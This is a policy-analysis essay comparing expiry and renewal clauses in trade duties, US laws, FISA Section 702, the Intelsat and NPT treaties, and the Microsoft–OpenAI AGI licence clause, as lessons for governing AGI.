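These reviews are much easier to count than renewals of laws in general, because each duty has a date, a published finding and a clear result. But the renewal rate still depends on which duties one includes. Suppose 100 duties reach their fifth year, nobody defends 30 of them, and the authorities renew 56 of the other 70. The rate is then 56% for all duties and 80% for those with a defender. The second figure is more relevant to a monopoly whose holder wants to keep it.

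The required finding is a prediction, and the Commerce Department's 1998 guidelines made it hard for exporters to win. The department would normally predict further dumping if dumping had continued under the duty, if imports had stopped (which suggested that the exporters could not sell at fair prices), or if dumping had stopped but imports had fallen sharply. An exporter would normally win only if it stopped dumping and still sold about as much as before.

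Argentina challenged this practice at the WTO in 2002. It presented a tally in which the department had predicted further dumping in every review where American producers took part. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the tally was not enough to prove that the department applied its guidelines mechanically, because the facts of each case might have justified the department's prediction.

The International Trade Commission's decisions have been less predictable, and it has ended some duties that producers defended. But a 1978 duty on Japanese steel strand for reinforcing concrete was still in force more than forty years later.

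Requiring a finding before renewal does not make renewal difficult if nearly any evidence can support the finding. How the test is worded and who applies it may matter more than the duty's default expiry.

### Tax cuts and assault weapons

In 2017 Congress cut taxes for individuals and companies, but set most of the individual cuts to expire at the end of 2025. As Underhill and Ayres explain, the expiry dates reduced the law's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Budget watchdogs said this hid the true cost, because a later Congress would probably extend the cuts. As they had expected, Congress made most of the cuts permanent in July 2025. The same act created new temporary deductions, including one for tips.

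The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines had a ten-year limit and lapsed in September 2004. That March, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to another gun bill. It then rejected the whole bill, and the House never voted on renewal.

If Congress had not renewed the tax cuts in 2025, tens of millions of households would have paid more tax within weeks. The party that passed the cuts also controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency. The weapons ban had many supporters, but few of them stood to lose money or a job when it ended, and its opponents were well organized. The ban would probably have survived if ending it had required a repeal vote, since a Senate with a majority for renewal would presumably not have voted for repeal.

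### What a high renewal rate means

If legislatures renew 90% of the agencies they review, the agencies may have captured the review process, or most of them may deserve to continue. If a state reviewed 100 boards and ten were useless, its renewal rate would be 90% whether it closed those ten or the ten with the least political support.

Interest groups may capture sunset reviews because an agency's staff and the people who benefit from it have a strong reason to attend hearings, while any one board costs taxpayers little. Baugus and Bose also discuss the theory that reviews mainly let politicians claim that they are holding the government to account. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar has described how legislators can also benefit from expiry dates, since a group may offer concessions to save a law it favors. A legislature that profits from renewals has a reason to keep extending a law temporarily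 rather than end it or make it permanent, much as Parliament did with the East India Company.

However, legislatures usually create agencies to meet a need, and some needs, such as restaurant inspections, last longer than six years. An approaching review may also lead an agency to correct its faults before the legislature sees them, so a sunset clause can work even when the result appears in the statistics only as another renewal.

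Gersen traces this more favorable view to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-year limit on military funding in the US Constitution. Hamilton argued that the limit would force Congress to reconsider the need for an army and vote on it in public, and would give the opposition regular chances to warn voters. Gersen doubts that this always works, because legislators may find temporary laws easier to pass and may examine them less closely at renewal.

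Ohio's many closures do not settle the question, because its small boards and temporary committees were probably both the least useful bodies under review and the ones with the fewest defenders. Comparing what independent reviewers recommended with what the legislature then did would provide better evidence. If a legislature repeatedly kept agencies that its own auditors wanted to close, capture would be the more likely explanation.

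### Section 702 and its eight expiry dates

In 2008 Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allowed American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between targets and Americans, and the main dispute is whether they should need a warrant to search this material for an American's communications.

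The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) lists some of the acts that moved the expiry date. The whole sequence is as follows:

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Renewed it for five years without changes |
| End of 2017 | Extended it for a few weeks |
| January 2018 | Renewed it with amendments to the end of 2023 |
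| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 in the annual defence bill |
| April 2024 | Renewed it with amendments for two years |
| April 2026 | Passed two short extensions, the second to 12 June |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse |

Counting both extensions in April 2026, Congress renewed Section 702 at seven of its eight expiry dates, or 88%. If the short extensions are treated as postponed decisions, Congress faced only four decisions and renewed the law in three, or 75%. On either count, a long series of renewals was a poor predictor of what happened next.

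The amended renewals are also hard to classify. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* credits the 2024 act with more than fifty reforms to protect Americans. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, testified to Congress that the same act greatly increased the range of companies the government could compel to help. Goitein (2026) argued that this worsened the programme's effect on privacy. Both descriptions can be accurate, so counting a renewal as "amended" does not show whether the power became narrower or broader.

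In June 2026, many members of both parties wanted Section 702 to include a warrant requirement, and President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed as a result. On 11 June the House rejected another temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, with opposition from both parties, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

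Under default-continue, the same vote would have left Section 702 in force.

### Surveillance after the lapse

The agencies continued to collect communications after 12 June. A special court approves the programme's procedures for up to a year at a time, and had reportedly done so in March 2026, a few weeks before the law was first due to expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, an existing order or directive remains valid until its own expiry date. Companies must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the statute ended.

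The Protect America Act, a temporary surveillance law from 2007, lapsed in February 2008, but a court held that the government could still enforce directives it had issued to a company before then. The two PATRIOT Act powers that lapsed in 2020 also remained available for investigations that had already begun. Congress replaced the Protect America Act with Section 702 in July 2008, so the Act would be counted as expired in a study covering only February but as replaced in one covering the whole year.

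Transition rules of this kind are useful because stopping every operation the moment a law expires could be dangerous. But they make the real end date depend on the last authorization before the deadline. If the agencies obtain a new one-year approval just before the law expires, they can keep operating for most of another year. The rule may also have made the lapse more likely, because members of Congress could vote against an extension in June without ending any surveillance that day.

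When the court's approval runs out, the government will generally have to apply for an individual order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. On 6 June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to find other ways to collect the information and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

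Section 702 was still lapsed in early December 2026. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore the section and warning that delay could lead to deaths. The government also says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme. Outsiders can't easily assess that figure because the underlying reports are secret. The court's March order was also still unpublished.

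Critics point to the FBI's past searches for Americans' communications. By the FBI's own count, these fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The approaching 2024 deadline may have helped to discipline the agency, although the court had also criticized its searches. Goitein warns that the FBI did not track all of its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

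The midterm elections have made the timing of renewal more important. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes over in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favors acting before then because he expects "a very different 702" next year. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organizations oppose this route. They argue in Demand Progress's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) that the next Congress will have more leverage to add protections such as a warrant requirement.

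As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702. If it does not, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the court's approval expires.

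## Treaties with a dated decision: Intelsat and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two treaties from the 1960s gave certain states a privileged position in a technology and set a date for reconsidering the arrangement. The first Intelsat agreement put the United States in control of a global system of communications satellites and required the members to negotiate new terms about five years later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them. It required a conference after twenty-five years to decide how much longer the treaty would last.

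### Intelsat's interim agreement

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries agreed to build a single global satellite system. They owned the satellites jointly. Each member's share of the votes equaled its share of the cost, which was called its quota. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up for the purpose, managed the system.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gives the United States a quota of 61%. Quotas shrank proportionally as new members joined, but newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, so the US share could not fall below 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives the figures as 60.1% and 50.5%, but with a 17% cap, a starting share of 60.1% could have fallen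 to just below half.

The United States held a majority of the votes, so it could block any decision and pass ordinary ones alone, as long as enough other members attended. On fourteen subjects, including budgets and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at first at least one European member had to agree. If the members had not settled certain urgent questions after sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, so Europe could not hold up the system indefinitely.

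The articles do not explicitly ban separate regional systems, although Forethought says these terms disallowed them. Only the preamble mentions a single system. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but concluded that they lacked the technology. The United States also controlled the rockets they would have needed to launch one.

In return for accepting American control, the other members got a timetable for replacing it:

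- By 1 January 1969 at the latest, the governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements.
- Within three months of that report, the United States had to convene a conference.
- The members then had to try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970.

The new terms had to protect existing investments and give every member a chance to influence policy. The outcome was otherwise open, and the committee even had to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. Article XV also kept the interim agreement in effect until a replacement entered into force, so if the talks ran late, the United States would keep its majority and COMSAT would remain manager.

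### Three years late

The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened on 24 February 1969, so the members met the first two deadlines. The head of the American delegation thought one meeting would be enough, but Abbott Washburn, who later led the delegation, recalls in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that reaching agreement took twenty-seven months.

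Japan and Australia proposed a compromise at a second conference in early 1970, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. Governments agreed on the text at a third conference in May 1971 and began signing it that August.

The new agreement could still have failed. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), it needed approval from two thirds of the members, together holding at least two thirds of the quotas. The United States could therefore have stopped it by not ratifying. The agreement also had to take effect within eighteen months of opening for signature. According to the Government of Malta's copy (1971), it entered into force on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline. If the members had missed the deadline, the interim agreement would have continued.

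The replacement arrived just over three years after the target date. Meanwhile, American companies benefited from the old arrangements. In the early 1970s the United States provided about 52% of Intelsat's capital but received 92% of its spending.

The agreement changed the American position in several ways:

| | Interim agreement | Definitive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 61% at first, and at least 50.6% | No more than 40% |
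| US power to block decisions | Complete | All the governors but three could outvote it |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate systems | No procedure | Permitted after consultation |

The handover of management followed a separate schedule. Intelsat had to appoint a director general by the end of 1976, and COMSAT's contract ended in February 1979. COMSAT could still get work after that, because the agreement required Intelsat to contract out technical tasks as far as practicable.

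A member that wanted a separate international system had to ask Intelsat whether it would be technically compatible and whether it would cause "significant economic harm". Intelsat had six months to answer, but could only make a recommendation. Washburn remembers a long argument about whether to punish members that ignored a recommendation, which ended with no penalty. Europe had pushed hardest for the right to build separate systems, but American companies also benefited later. By 1985 the FCC had approved several private systems that would compete with Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if the other members objected.

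### Why the United States gave ground

The interim agreement did not oblige the United States to accept any particular reform, and delay did it little harm. It had made its main concession in 1964, when it promised to renegotiate later in exchange for a quick start on favorable terms. Forethought argues that the United States cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use, because it wanted a success in the space race and a system that reached developing countries. By 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited continent, so control mattered less than it had before.

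Both sides also expected the American lead in technology to shrink. That made Europe willing to wait and the United States less attached to a majority it might not be able to justify for long. Washburn says COMSAT's managers saw change as inevitable. Intelsat had grown from 11 countries to 69 by the start of the talks and 79 by the end, and other countries' use of the satellites was growing faster than America's.

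The United States also wanted European cooperation in the space programme that would follow Apollo. A letter published by the State Department's Office of the Historian discusses how to reconcile this with a strong Intelsat.

Washburn had led the American delegation and spoke to COMSAT's own history project fourteen years later, so he may make the outcome sound smoother than it was. He says that COMSAT's chairman during part of the talks seemed to take the changes as a personal defeat. But his account fits the terms of the agreement, which gave COMSAT six more years and protected its investment.

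The date guaranteed the other members a chance to ask for more, and American interests seem to explain why they got it. A state that expected its lead to grow would have had good reason to let the talks drag on. Forethought, which recommends Intelsat as a model for an AGI project, acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such a bargain for AGI.

### The NPT's twenty-five-year clause

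The NPT, which took effect in 1970, recognizes the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In exchange, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The privilege belongs to a group rather than a single holder. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

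Article X.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after twenty-five years. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) quotes the clause, which let the members continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods, but not end it immediately. The decision needed a majority of all the members, so an absence or abstention had the same effect as a vote against. The clause had no provision for what would happen if neither option won a majority.

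### Extension without a vote

The conference opened in New York in April 1995. According to the Acronym Institute (1995), a British disarmament group, 175 of the treaty's 178 members attended, and a majority of the full membership was 90. Canada proposed indefinite extension, and its proposal eventually had 111 sponsors, including Canada. Indonesia led a group of 14 with a rival proposal for renewable terms of twenty-five years. Mexico submitted a third text.

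The members could not agree on how to hold the vote. According to the Acronym Institute, the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, therefore asked them to accept that a majority supported indefinite extension, rather than asking everyone to support it. On 11 May nobody objected, and the treaty became permanent without a vote.

Malaysia's delegate then told the conference that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. That seems unlikely, since at least 22 sponsors of Canada's proposal would have had to change sides. But only a secret ballot could have shown how many had signed under pressure. Syria also refused to accept the extension as long as Israel stayed outside the treaty.

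The supporters of indefinite extension offered several promises in return:

- The members would hold a review conference every five years, with more preparatory meetings beforehand.
- A list of principles and objectives called for a treaty banning nuclear tests, a ban on producing material for weapons, and further disarmament.
- A resolution sponsored by Russia, Britain and the United States supported a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

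Selezneva (2025) notes that people called this package "permanence with accountability". The promises were politically binding, but they did not amend the treaty. Malaysia complained that the nuclear-weapon states had refused to accept specific disarmament measures with deadlines.

Some members have argued that the extension depended on the promises in the other two decisions because the conference adopted those first. The nuclear-weapon states and their allies treat each decision as independent, and the wording supports their reading. The extension decision, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), emphasizes the other two decisions, but the only reason it gives for continuing the treaty is that a majority exists for extending it.

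### Did the non-nuclear states lose their leverage?

Before May 1995, the nuclear-weapon states needed votes from countries that wanted disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* suggests that strong American support for a test ban before the conference probably contributed to the result. Four days after the decision, China tested a nuclear weapon, and in June France announced that it would resume testing.

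Both countries stopped testing in 1996, and the test-ban treaty opened for signature that September, so the nuclear-weapon states acted on some of their promises. But the test ban has still not entered into force, states have not negotiated the ban on producing weapons material, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone.

Malaysia had warned that indefinite extension would give the nuclear-weapon states "a carte blanche". Another statement to the conference, in the Federation of American Scientists' *1995 Review and Extension Conference*, complained that the extension left the treaty's imbalances intact. Dissatisfied members can still criticize the nuclear-weapon states at the five-yearly reviews, but the treaty continues regardless of the outcome. The reviews of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended in deadlock over a regional issue, most recently Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review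 Conference ends with a whimper*). In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds the members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

However, the non-nuclear states may not have had much leverage to lose. Their strongest threat was to endanger the treaty, which most of them relied on to keep their neighbors from building nuclear weapons.

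Warhead numbers do not fit the complaint either. By Malaysia's count, the two largest arsenals held 38,700 warheads in 1970 and 40,000 in 1995, although the extension decision was approaching throughout that period. The world total has since fallen to roughly 12,000, with no further decision due. The end of the Cold War probably mattered far more than the treaty's expiry clause.

### Renegotiating the terms or choosing a duration

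Intelsat's members could renegotiate almost everything, including votes, management and the status of rival systems, whereas the NPT conference could only choose how long the existing treaty would last. Amendments required a separate procedure, in which any of the five nuclear-weapon states could veto them. A country that disliked the treaty's terms could instead ask for a shorter extension or a promise outside the treaty.

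The NPT's narrower question was easier to answer on time. Its conference took less than four weeks, while Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on a text and almost two more to bring it into force. But Intelsat's members obtained binding changes to the American position, whereas the NPT's non-nuclear members obtained political commitments.

The NPT decision also removed the date from the treaty. The renewable terms that Malaysia supported would have led to another conference around 2020. Malaysia's delegate conceded that these terms would in effect have extended the treaty indefinitely, but they would have given members a legal basis for judging the nuclear-weapon states' record at each conference. If a clause offers permanence as an option, one majority vote can end all later reviews of the treaty's duration.

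Intelsat's members faced no consequence when they missed their target, which was a weakness of the agreement. An automatic cut in its votes on 1 January 1970, for example, could have given the United States a reason to hurry, but the United States would probably not have signed such an agreement in 1964. COMSAT's management contract had a firm end date, and Intelsat took over in 1979 as planned. By then the members had decided who would succeed COMSAT, and the new director general had had about two years to prepare.

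## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, in 2019, the two agreed that Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI. This limit depended on a condition, whereas Intelsat's members and the drafters of the NPT had set dates for their decisions. This is the only known case in which rights to the most advanced AI depended on what the technology could do. In April 2026, before anyone had used the condition, the companies replaced it with dates.

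OpenAI granted the right and Microsoft held it. The right covered OpenAI's technology rather than a whole field, so Google and others could still build rival systems. OpenAI could also sell its own products, even though Microsoft's licence was "exclusive". Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site in California, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described these terms in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies.

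### The 2019 bargain

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. It needed a lot of money for computing power, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI (2019) explained that selling a product would have changed its focus, so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the licences would fund the work on AGI and that OpenAI did not have to license any particular technology.

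OpenAI later said on its website that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would "only apply to pre-AGI technology" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). On this wording, Microsoft would not have received the AGI system but might have kept the older models. Press accounts often describe the clause more broadly, as ending all of Microsoft's access. The companies published only summaries of their contract, so it is hard to tell which reading is right.

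The contract also had an end date. Microsoft (2025) confirmed in January 2025 that its access to OpenAI's technology and its share of revenue would continue through 2030. In effect, the term would end at AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the condition in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. That probably also explains why nobody insisted on defining AGI precisely.

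### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. An AI with expert knowledge of every academic subject could still be unable to do most paid work.

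Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the charter definition may be impossible to apply, because measuring whether AI outperforms people at most work may require companies to use it for that work first. They may hold back for legal or ethical reasons. The commentary compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after events such as hurricanes. Vague wording in early bonds led to long disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, so newer ones rely on triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place.

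A more concrete definition is known only from press reports. In December 2024 The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes the test slightly differently, as requiring a model that actually generates $100 billion. A forecast might be enough to meet the first test, but the second requires the money to have been generated, and OpenAI was expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024.

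Evidence from the Musk trial helps explain the reported threshold. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return close to that figure. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, so under this definition Microsoft would have lost access only around the time its investment could pay out in full.

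A profit threshold would be easier for accountants to check than the charter's definition, but it is a poor measure of what an AI system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a product of modest ability with billions of users, or build AGI and lose money on it.

### The board's independence

OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft had no seat on it. In November 2023 the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, hundreds of whom threatened to leave, and the board reinstated Altman within days.

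Court documents reviewed by GeekWire show that Altman discussed candidates for a new board with Microsoft's leaders during those days. Nadella replied "No" when asked about one person, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave another a "strong strong no". Microsoft helped screen the people who could cut off its access to future models, though it did not pick the new board by itself.

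Like James I and Charles I, who never invoked the condition in the East India Company's 1609 charter, OpenAI's board never declared AGI.

### The October 2025 agreement

In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to abandon the cap on investors' profits and turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft could block this because its 2019 investment gave it approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure. GeekWire reports that a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025.

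OpenAI had leverage of its own. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025).

The two companies reached a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) gave the main terms:

- If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it.
- Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.
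- Its rights to research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Its licence would remain exclusive until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

The research methods were the confidential techniques OpenAI used to develop its models. The same rule covered models meant only for internal use or research. Microsoft's longer-lasting rights included model weights (the numbers a model learns during training) and the code for running the models. A declaration of AGI would therefore no longer have ended Microsoft's access to the products it sold to customers.

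The panel removed OpenAI's power to decide alone whether it had reached AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that the companies gave no clear definition of AGI, criteria for judging it or list of panel members. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Nadella had dismissed claims of an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The FCC, by comparison, had a public fourteen-point checklist for judging the Bell companies.

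On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding, including up to $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure people that their agreement had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were the same.

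### Dates replace the condition

Two months later, the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied.

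The table compares the terms the companies made public. Azure is Microsoft's cloud-computing service, and the API is the interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No role in the announced terms |
| Models and products | Through 2030, excluding AGI | Through 2032, including AGI | Through 2032 |
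| Research methods | No separate term announced | Until verification or through 2030 | No change announced |
| Exclusivity | API only on Azure through 2030 | Licence and Azure API exclusive until AGI | None, though products ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue payments | Through 2030 | Until verification | Through 2030, with a cap |

The February 2026 statement left the October terms in place. In April the companies did not say what would happen to the rights to research methods, so the AGI condition may still apply to those rights.

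### Who gained from declaring AGI

Under the October agreement, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Reuters puts the share at about 20%. GeekWire reports that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so at that level a year's delay in verification would have been worth about $4 billion to Microsoft. Once the payments stopped, Microsoft would have recovered up to $1.1 billion of this a year through the higher value of its 27% stake in OpenAI. Its net loss would have been about $2.9 billion a year, and more as OpenAI grew.

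A declaration would also have lifted a restriction on Microsoft. The October agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, but any models it built for this with OpenAI's technology had to stay within limits on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI.

Amazon's investment may have given OpenAI another reason to declare AGI. Amazon committed $15 billion at first and another $35 billion only if OpenAI met certain conditions. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

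OpenAI never formally declared AGI, though Altman reportedly said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025. A declaration would also have had other drawbacks, since Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and could have challenged the declaration in court. After October 2025, OpenAI also needed the panel to agree.

### Why the companies dropped the condition

Both companies gained certainty in April. Under the October terms, Microsoft's income could have ended suddenly if a panel verified AGI, while OpenAI might have had to keep paying indefinitely if the panel never did. After April, Microsoft could count on payments through 2030, and OpenAI knew when they would end and the most they could total. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) gives the reported cap, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue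 at a 20% share.

Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* repeats an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. The estimate seems to assume that uncapped payments would have continued until then. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, for example, OpenAI would have saved much of that money anyway.

In February, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that stop at AGI, because it now considered AGI "a near term thing" (*Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). This is the most direct evidence that the AGI condition became less attractive as AGI seemed to get closer. A company finds partners and investors more easily if its contracts are not about to end.

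However, a belief that AGI was near should also have made OpenAI want to keep the condition in its existing contract. Suppose that verification would have canceled $20 billion of payments. If OpenAI put the chance of verification at 50%, the condition was worth $10 billion to it. If Microsoft put the chance at 10%, it would have paid at most $2 billion to remove the condition. With those beliefs, the companies would have left the clause alone. Since they changed it, either OpenAI doubted that a panel would rule in its favor, or it wanted something else from Microsoft more.

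In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring, and SoftBank's funding depended on that approval. This is probably the main reason OpenAI agreed to have a panel verify any declaration of AGI and gave Microsoft rights to models developed after AGI.

By April 2026 the restructuring was complete, and OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause of the talks was OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their contract. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so the amendment seemed to approve what was already happening. The amendment also ended the risk of a lawsuit shortly before OpenAI tried to sell shares to the public. CBS News'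 *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported the IPO filing in June, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion.

The cloud deals and the need for capital explain the timing better than the vague definition of AGI does. The definition had been vague since 2019, and the October agreement still made exclusivity and the revenue share depend on AGI. But the vagueness made the clause easier to give up, since neither company could predict its value.

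### How far the case applies to a treaty

The clause never reached a panel, so it provides no evidence about how experts would judge a claim of AGI or whether the losing side would accept their decision. It does show that a condition can seem harmless when the parties sign a contract and become a serious problem once they expect it to be met. States that agreed on a trigger while AGI seemed distant could face the same problem, although a trigger that is easier to measure than "AGI" might reduce it.

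A treaty would be much harder to change. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the April changes themselves over a few weeks, whereas an AGI consortium might need dozens of governments to ratify an amendment. A bad definition could therefore stay in force for years, but the holder would also find it harder to bargain a good one away.

Microsoft and OpenAI could settle their differences with shares, cloud purchases and a cap on payments. Money is less useful when states disagree about whether ending a monopoly would be dangerous, because paying one government does not make anyone else safer.

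OpenAI originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence because of its mission to benefit humanity. The public was not a party to the contract and could not object when the terms changed, though the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year discussing the 2025 restructuring with OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Governments that received income from an AGI consortium could similarly agree among themselves to weaken its end condition, even if that condition was meant to protect people in countries outside the consortium.

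## What the default rule does to renewal

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their AGI clause before anyone used it. Most of the older clauses did come up for decision, though often not when planned. The table compares the main cases by the five choices in an expiry clause and by outcome. An "ordinary law" is one that the legislature passes by its normal procedure.

| Case | What ends it | If nobody acts | Who decides | Vote needed | What continues afterward | Outcome |
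|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Date | Expires | Nobody | None | Later patents on the same product | Most end on schedule |
| US copyrights | Date | Expires | Congress and president | Ordinary law | Trademarks | Extended until 1998, then expired from 2019 |
| East India Company, 1609 | Finding that the trade was unprofitable | Continues | King | One person | Trade during three years' notice | King never gave notice |
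| East India Company, 1709–1833 | Notice after a guaranteed term (for China after 1813, a date) | Continues (for China after 1813, expires) | Parliament | Ordinary law | Government of India | India trade opened in 1813, China trade in 1833 |
| Bank of England | Notice and repayment after a guaranteed term | Continues | Parliament | Ordinary law | — | Renewed nine times, never dissolved |
| First and Second Banks of the United States | Date | Expires | Congress and president | Ordinary law | State charter (Second Bank) | Both expired |
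| US broadcast licences since 1996 | Finding of poor service or serious violations | Continues | FCC | Majority of commissioners | Licence during a pending application | Nearly all renewed |
| Bell companies' restrictions, 1984–1996 | Proof that a company could not impede competition | Continues | Judge | One person | — | No general release |
| Bell companies' restrictions from 1996 | Checklist and public-interest test | Continues | FCC | Majority of commissioners | Safeguards, most for three years | Released state by state, 1999–2003 |
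| State agencies under sunset review | Date | Expires | Legislature | Ordinary law | Sometimes the same rules under another body | 104 of 505 ended |
| Section 702 surveillance | Date | Expires | Congress and president | Ordinary law | Existing orders, for up to a year | Renewed at seven dates, lapsed at the eighth |
| Intelsat's interim agreement | Replacement treaty | Continues | Member states | Two thirds of members, with two thirds of quotas | COMSAT's management for six years | Replaced three years late |
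| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Decision after 25 years | Not specified | Member states | Majority of all members | Five-yearly reviews | Made permanent |
| Microsoft's OpenAI licence before October 2025 | AGI, or the end of 2030 | Continues until the date | OpenAI's board | Board decision | Possibly the older models | Rewritten before use |

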